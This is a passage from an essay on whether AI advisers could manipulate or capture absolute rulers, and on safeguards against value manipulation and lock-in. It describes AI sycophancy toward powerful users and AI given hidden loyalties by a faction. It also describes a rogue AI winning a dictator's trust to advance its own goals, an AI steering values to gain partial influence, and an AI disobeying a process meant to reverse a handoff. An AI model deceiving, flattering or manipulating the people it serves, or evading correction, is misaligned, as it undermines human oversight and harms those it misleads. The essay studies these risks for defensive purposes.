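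The two sets of results are compatible. More flattery leaves people closer to where they started, but an ordinary chatbot also raises points they had not considered. About 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning, which may be more opposition than a dictator hears from his cabinet. However, few participants had much pride at stake in how they split a few dollars. A ruler who asks whether his purge was justified is more like Cheng and colleagues' participants, who were defending their own conduct.

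Market pressure may not make chatbots much more sycophantic, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. But a ruler doesn't have to use a commercial chatbot. If engineers train an AI adviser on his approval, they have the same reasons to please him as his ministers do.

Even a ruler who wanted a blunt AI adviser would find it hard to choose one. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two tests of sycophancy ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of whether models give in on facts, but the least sycophantic on a broader test that included moral disputes.

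### Whether rulers are like ordinary users

An AI adviser might defer more to a ruler than to anyone else, but the evidence that models respond to rank is mixed. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and it hardly mattered whether users claimed to be beginners or advanced. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that such labels describe skill rather than social standing, and that models defer more to recognised positions, such as board-certified physician. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also found that models generally gave way more often as the user's stated authority rose.

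Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, found that professional authority, institutional affiliation and repeated pressure could all affect an AI's clinical decisions. Rulers might influence an AI in similar ways, since they have more authority than any doctor and can repeat themselves as often as they like.

Rulers may also respond to advice differently from the public. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a study in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident and made worse forecasts, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. The study tested only one forecasting task, but it suggests that leadership experience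 does not protect people from bad advice.

Training might help rulers resist capture by an AI adviser. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point a target identification task, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less likely to trust the algorithm too much or too little than members of the public of similar age and education. This result may not extend to rulers, because the cadets were volunteers at the start of their careers and a target has a correct identity that an officer can check. A ruler's intelligence service can check an adviser's facts, but it cannot look up whether the adviser's values are right.

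### Who might control the adviser

The developer has the most direct control over an AI adviser because it chooses the training and instructions. It could make the adviser favour its own interests. It could also influence the ruler by accident, as the chatbots with neutral instructions influenced their users. A ruler who took over the company would still depend on its engineers, unless he could inspect their work himself.

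A faction might influence the adviser without the ruler or the developer knowing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could give AI systems hidden loyalties and use them to seize power. Such a group might prefer to leave the ruler in place and work through his adviser, since the ruler would then take the blame.

Someone might be able to mislead a ruler through his AI adviser without altering the AI. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked models trivia questions and added a note that a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. In most models, the note was more effective than a user's claim to be an expert. By altering the models' internal activity, Kumar and Chopra could greatly reduce deference to sources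 with much less effect on deference to users. If the result carries over from trivia to politics, an adviser trained not to flatter the ruler could therefore still be misled by whoever writes the ruler's intelligence reports.

The AI itself could also control the ruler. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a rogue AI could persuade a dictator to advance its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages, perhaps after earning his trust. A long record of good advice would help it earn that trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

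None of these controllers would have to change the ruler's values to profit from him. A dictator who gives an AI more data centres in return for better weapons still wants what he wanted before. Or suppose a ruler who cares about keeping his country safe orders mass arrests because his adviser falsely told him that a minority was planning a revolt. His values are the same, so he has not been captured, but the adviser has decided how he uses his power.

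Misleading a ruler in this way is probably easier than changing what he values, since the experimental evidence that AI can change beliefs and opinions is much clearer than the evidence that it can change lasting priorities. It is also easier to undo, because a ruler who discovers that the revolt was invented has a reason to release the prisoners, while one who has come to hate the minority does not.

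Whether an adviser could instil that hatred is uncertain, since settled adults seldom change their values permanently. But a ruler might consult the same adviser every day for thirty years, with no opposition newspaper to contradict it.

### Changing values without seizing power

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* that an AI with unusual values would not have to hide them until it could take over the world. Human customs and tastes change all the time, and an eloquent, tireless AI could help to change them openly by writing essays and making videos. If it already talked to billions of people a day, it could take its values for granted in conversation or imply that elites share them. In Grace's example, an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X might design a flag with that pattern and give it a meaning that people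 would want to spread.

Grace thinks this may serve the AI's goals better than waiting for a chance to seize everything. Suppose control of the whole future is worth 100 to the AI. A one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over the world is worth 0.1, while an even chance of gaining 1% of the influence over the future is worth 0.5. The AI might lose its 1% in later struggles over values, but she points out that it might also end up with more.

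Grace's argument mostly concerns surface values, such as fashions and things people want as a means to an end, and she does not claim that such changes must be bad. If people like sending one another messages, they lose little when the symbols they use gradually change to suit an AI. A commenter replied that much depends on how "grabby" the AI's values are. Values that some stripes would satisfy leave room for other values, but values that require everyone to spend all their time making stripes do not. Grace adds that she had not thought the argument through at length.

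Human-led lock-in would make this strategy easier, because the AI would have to persuade only the ruler. Grace expects open attempts to change values to be more visible than secret plotting, but a ruler's conversations with his AI adviser are private. Suppose that over many years the adviser persuades him to share its goals. He still gives the orders and every system obeys him, so the lock-in looks human-led. But if an adviser with the opposite goals could have persuaded him just as easily, the AI's goals are determining the future, and the lock-in is AI-led in substance.

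A ruler who comes to agree with his AI adviser has not necessarily been captured. The adviser may simply have corrected him, if it gave him honest reasons and he could have tested them against other advisers who disagreed.

### Rulers who do not listen

Some rulers may be too rigid for anyone to capture or correct. The callous or vengeful people Davidson expects to seize power would have little interest in arguments about other people's suffering.

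How far security and wealth would soften such a ruler depends on why he is cruel. If he jailed his critics because they might overthrow him, he could release them once they no longer posed a threat, but if he jailed them for revenge, security would give him no reason to release them and would let him continue for longer. In either case, security would also let him hire more capable advisers, as Egorov and Sonin's model implies, but he would have less need to follow their advice.

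People who ignore moral argument can still be manipulated. A vengeful ruler might refuse every plea for mercy and still believe an adviser who tells him who has insulted him. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had much the same effect after the researchers accounted for personality, although their participants probably included few people who would seize a country. If ruthless people respond to flattery as others do, the plasticity argument faces its worst case, because these rulers may be open to capture even when moral argument doesn't correct them.

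Even a stubborn ruler would have practical reasons to rely on AI. Davidson thinks people are more likely than very capable AI systems to make disastrous mistakes with threats and commitments, but that a person who followed AI advice could avoid them. A ruler might start by trusting an AI adviser on how to deter an enemy, and later accept its judgment about which countries or people are enemies.

### A ruler who fixes his own values

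Imagine a sixty-year-old ruler who knows these dangers and no longer trusts his future judgement. He believes that members of a certain minority should never hold office. He has engineers build this belief and his other values into an AI system, store copies in several places and put the system in charge of the army. The system blocks any order that conflicts with the stored values.

Flatterers can no longer change the country's policy by changing the ruler's mind. Ten years later, his granddaughter marries a man from the minority. The ruler gets to know the man's family, decides that the ban is unjust and orders the system to lift it. The system refuses because the order conflicts with the stored values. The ruler explains that he has changed his mind for good reasons, but he would say the same if a foreign agent had manipulated him.

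If the ruler had kept the power to override the system, a manipulator would only have to persuade him to use it. Without that power, he is governed by a copy of himself at sixty. Because he can't change the system, no one can capture it by manipulating him, but no one can correct it by convincing him it is wrong either.

Even the safety is incomplete. If flatterers had taught him at fifty-five to despise the minority, the system would preserve that contempt. Anyone who knew of the plan would also try hardest to influence him just before the engineers started work. Afterwards, the system would have to apply old values to new circumstances, which is harder than storing them. It might have to decide, for example, who belongs to the minority after three generations of mixed marriages.

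For everyone else, it is sometimes better if a ruler's values are fixed. In the earlier toy model, suppose bad values turn good with a probability of 1% per generation and good values turn bad with a probability of 2%. Rulers who stay open will then have good values a third of the time in the long run. If a ruler has a 50% chance of being right today, fixing his values gives better odds. If his chance is 20%, as it might be for someone who seized power by force, staying open is better. Unfortunately, the ruler makes the decision, and he may feel sure that he is right in either case.

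### Heirs and successors

A ruler who leaves his values open to change also leaves room for his successor to choose different ones. But a capable heir is a potential rival. Egorov and Sonin extend their model over time to study the succession problem of insecure dictators. In a newer model that the political scientist Scott Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him in a coup. A ruler who fears a coup may prefer a weak heir or name none. When he dies, his AI adviser could then know more about running the country than anyone alive.

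Heirs may also be easier to capture than the rulers they replace, because they are young. Suppose an AI system advises a ruler, tutors his heir, and later tutors the heir's children. It would learn about the heir and his children from their infancy, and none of them would remember life without it. Whoever controlled the system could be patient. If each succession gave the controller a 10% chance of capturing the new ruler for good, the chance of at least one capture in ten successions would be 65%.

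The heir's youth also makes him the best hope for correcting the ruler's mistakes. A prince who studied abroad and befriended people his father despised might reverse his father's policies. The father can prevent this by keeping him at home with an approved tutor.

If AI protected a ruler from coups and revolts, and medicine stopped him ageing, he might never have a successor who could undo his mistakes.

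## Ways to stay open to correction and resist manipulation

A prince who studies abroad may come home with better values, or with the values of people who befriended him to influence his country. Keeping him at home prevents both. Ideally, he would have selective openness, meaning he would change his values for good reasons and resist every other kind of influence.

Nobody knows how to give a person perfect selective openness, but even a partial version would help. In the earlier toy model, bad values turned good with a probability of 2% per generation and good values turned bad with a probability of 6%, so values were good only 25% of the time in the long run. A safeguard that prevents 80% of the changes for the worse, and mistakenly prevents 20% of the changes for the better, raises that figure to 57%. If a controller swaps these two percentages, it falls to 8%. A safeguard's value therefore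 depends on how accurately it blocks tricks while letting reasons through, and it can do harm if the wrong person adjusts it.

### Accuracy rules and warnings

The simplest safeguard is to make AI systems tell the truth. GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, though it could still mislead people with true facts. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* imagines such a rule spreading as independent groups write standards for truthful AI and industry bodies or governments enforce them. In this scenario, the certified systems mostly report what different groups believe on disputed questions, so people with very different views are willing to use them.

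Training a model to be accurate is harder than training it to persuade. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations for persuasion training, with people who report their opinions afterward. Training for accuracy requires experts to check the model's answers. Even experts may not be able to check philosophical arguments, because people have little idea what makes a philosophical explanation correct, as a commenter on her essay pointed out. An accuracy rule therefore protects people's values mainly where those values depend on facts.

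A developer can delete an accuracy rule, and a government can change what counts as accurate. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, technology companies train AI systems to counter disinformation, rewarding the replies that best change users' minds. The systems learn to persuade people of whatever the official experts believe, so whoever picks the experts controls what the systems persuade people to believe.

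Warnings leave the judgement to users, but the evidence that they work is discouraging. In later experiments with biased writing assistants, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. A general warning may fail because writers still can't tell which of their thoughts came from the assistant. More specific help, such as showing people an AI's wrong answers or rebutting particular claims, worked better in the experiments on factual beliefs.

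A controller might not mind a warning. A ministry could label its chatbot as a government service, take credit for being honest, and keep most of the chatbot's influence.

### Rival systems and personal filters

If people consult several AI systems with different owners, one system may reveal what another leaves out. This works best when the systems fail independently. If each of three assistants has a 20% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.8% when the failures are independent and 20% when they run on the same model. Real assistants are probably somewhere in between, since their developers train them on much of the same web text. A ruler can also block foreign assistants, and many people will never ask for a second opinion.

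Barnes wants personal AI filters that sort manipulative material from informative material before a person sees it. A filter might rewrite a speech to keep its ideas and remove its charisma, or replace the presenter of a video with someone less attractive. But an abolitionist's account of a slave auction ought to upset people, and a filter that removed the emotion would weaken a good argument.

A filter also gives its owner great power over the user. If the owner hides a scandal, the user may never learn that there was anything to find. She can check the first filter with a second, but then she has to trust the second owner, and adding a third raises the same problem. She doesn't need a perfectly trustworthy owner, though, as long as some owners gain by exposing others and she is free to switch. If a ruler licenses every filter, owners no longer gain by exposing each other and she is no longer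 free to switch.

Barnes thinks there is probably a "point of no return" after which those who control persuasive AI can take over any attempt to certify the truth. She therefore wants people to adopt trustworthy filters early, so that they are protected later. However, filters need updates to recognise new kinds of manipulation, which gives anyone who can update them a way to corrupt them.

### Slow and reversible changes

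If a parliament can't tell whether someone has manipulated it, it can at least check later whether it still wants the same thing. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Delay should filter out some manipulation, because most of a persuasive conversation's effect fades within months. But delay is much less useful against a controller who repeats the conversation every month, unless critics can speak during the wait.

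Delay can also harm people. If a parliament took ten years to confirm that slavery should end, people would remain enslaved during that time. Lawmakers could let laws that free people take effect at once and delay laws that enslave them, but this would build a moral view into the procedure. A more neutral rule would delay only actions that are hard to undo, such as executing prisoners or destroying an archive. Abolition could then pass quickly because a later parliament could reverse it, although the people it freed would have reason to fear that reversal.

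Such procedures bind a parliament when courts and voters can hold it to them. An absolute ruler who imposes a waiting period on himself can lift it whenever he wants.

### What the law and companies prohibit

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it reads the ban, although they are not binding, as Radel-Cormann notes in *Prohibited AI practices* (2025). Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

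- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. They impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently than they otherwise would.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

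The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban is broad in some ways. It can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, for example when an AI system has learned manipulative techniques because they earned it rewards in training. The Commission also notes that accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a person's decision. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, and it doesn't require regulators to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission warns that exploiting children could help shape their values in harmful ways.

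The harm threshold makes the main ban much narrower. The Commission mostly means physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, though wider harm to society can add to these. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Commission's view that systems unlikely to cause significant harm are "in principle outside the scope". A regulator might be able to show that the government news assistant, which reported only true stories about crimes by refugees, misled a reader. It would then have to show that the stories changed what she did, and that her behaviour was likely to cause significant harm. This would be hard to prove if she merely stopped caring about refugees or voted for a stricter party, even though her new values might affect her decisions for the rest of her life.

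The Act also restrains companies more than governments. It doesn't cover AI used exclusively for national security, and each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. But no single member government can repeal the Act, so citizens have some protection from a ruler who controls their national parliament.

Companies can change their own rules much more easily. OpenAI once tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests for severe risks. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

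In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model crosses this threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. A slow change in what people value might never meet that description. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, in which it asks them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments.

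### When protection becomes lock-in

A society could make such protections very strong by certifying one standard of truth, filtering out everything else and requiring a century of agreement before any important value changed. These measures would block manipulators, but also abolitionists. Strong protection against value change is therefore a form of lock-in, like the machine in which a ruler stored his values.

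Even well-meant rules can have this effect on a smaller scale. Barnes expects that people who try to make AI truthful will struggle to avoid locking in their own biases and assumptions. She cites Facebook's fact-checking, which at one time led it to remove posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Moral views have also depended on expert opinion. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so an AI certified as truthful in 1960 by comparison with expert opinion would have corrected anyone who disagreed. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses would risk making errors permanent before anyone can see them.

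Weaker rules could protect only the conditions under which people judge for themselves, such as access to critics, the right to leave a group and time to reconsider. They would leave more room for moral correction, but also for a skilful persuader who stays within the rules. How much of that risk to accept depends partly on how good current values are, since someone who thinks those values are badly wrong would expect to gain more from changing them.

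### Handing decisions to AI that can change its mind

Bentham's Bulldog thinks current values are probably badly wrong, because nearly every past society made terrible moral errors, and he doubts people will correct them in time. In June 2026 he proposed handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values through moral argument. He expects such systems to become wiser, kinder and quicker than people. If there are moral truths, they should find them and act on them. If there are none, they should follow a compromise among the views people would reach after ideal reflection, weighted by each view's share of supporters.

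Before any handoff, he wants strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims. They should do well on tests of philosophy and should first have made good decisions about smaller matters, such as running a company. They should also be selectively open, which means being willing to revise their values but keeping their preferences fairly stable and changing them only for good reasons. The proposal would escape the problem of manipulation only if developers had already built this selective openness into AI systems, and nobody knows how to produce it in people.

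#### Misleading the AI by argument

An AI would be easier to manipulate than a human ruler in one respect, because an attacker who stole a copy could try thousands of arguments on it in private, then present the original with the one that worked. But an AI could also have better defences. Its operators could test a new argument on a hundred fresh copies, each with a different critic, and restore an earlier version if the change in the AI's values looked like a mistake. This might fail if all the copies had the same flaw, since they might all accept the same bad argument.

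He responds to the worry about misguided reflection by saying he would trust only AI systems that had proved very good at philosophy. It is hard to see how they could prove this. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about the questions it would have to settle. In a later essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and that success is not guaranteed.

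The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems should be good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. These systems will often have to extend human concepts to new situations, and he thinks philosophy is central to doing this well. Developers could test such a system on familiar cases, but people might need the AI's help to reflect on unfamiliar ones, and that help could influence what they endorse.

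#### Rewriting its values directly

Whoever controls an AI system's training can alter the system without persuading it. The retraining of Llama 2 and the edit to Grok changed what those models said, though nobody knows how hard it would be to rewrite the deeper values of a much more capable system. Still, a developer can install one edited model everywhere at once, while a regime that indoctrinates people needs years and gets uneven results.

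To guard against power grabs, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an international project could build the AI systems that will run the world, or that regulators could stop any AI that serves one group's narrow interests from gaining too much power. He also suggests that governments could instead require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan, while human and AI investigators check that the models are not colluding.

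Critics of the essay replied that states and companies could still rewrite the AI systems, and that relying on agreement among a few companies' models would leave only a few people to corrupt. He answered that an AI controlled by a company or state presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that if a state did build a virtuous AI, it is unclear why it would be bad to let it decide. One critic then described a company that builds a truly virtuous AI, waits for society to hand over power, and only then rewrites it. Because the AI would by then run every institution, the company could take control of all of them with a single edit.

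The critic's argument seems stronger. Careful selection shows what an AI is like on the day of the handoff, but the danger lasts as long as anyone can edit the AI. If the chance of a successful hostile edit were 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one in 200 years would be 63%.

Giving political rights to AI systems, which he considers one of the more promising routes to a handoff, has a similar weakness. If every digital mind had a vote, whoever could afford to run the most copies might win every election, and could choose the voters' values beforehand. Forethought's podcast with him also mentions electing AI representatives.

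If engineers made an AI's values impossible to edit, nobody could repair a mistake in its training, and persuading the AI would be the only way to change its values. Anthropic currently asks Claude, in its constitution, not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it. This is sensible while developers can't verify what their models value, but it means that anyone who takes over the company or passes for its legitimate management could change those values. Requiring several independent institutions to approve each edit would be safer, as long as they stayed independent.

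#### Keeping a way back

People could also keep a veto over the AI's decisions. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He adds that people will accept the moral advice they find easy, so the errors left for AI to correct will be the ones people least want to give up. He may be right, but a manipulated AI would also give advice that people resisted. And unlike chess players, who can see who won, people who overruled their AI on a moral question might never find out which side was right.

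He thinks an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. That would work only if the AI systems obeyed the process or people kept enough power to enforce it. An AI whose values someone had rewritten might disobey, and by then it might control the police and the courts, leaving people too little power to enforce the process.

His view of the stakes helps explain why he would take such risks. He guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral views would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future with no moral guidance would achieve less than a tenth of the compromise's value. If both fractions were exactly a tenth and the unguided future were worth 1, the compromise would be worth 10. If a failed handoff were worth 0, trying for the compromise would be the better bet as long as the chance of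 failure was below 90%. But a captured AI could do great harm, and if failure were worth −10, the chance would have to be below 45%.

This calculation leaves out the option of waiting. People who keep power can hand it over later, once they know more, but may be unable to take it back from an AI. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human control may also become irreversible, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. A ruler with obedient AI systems could lock in such institutions while everyone else was still waiting for better evidence.
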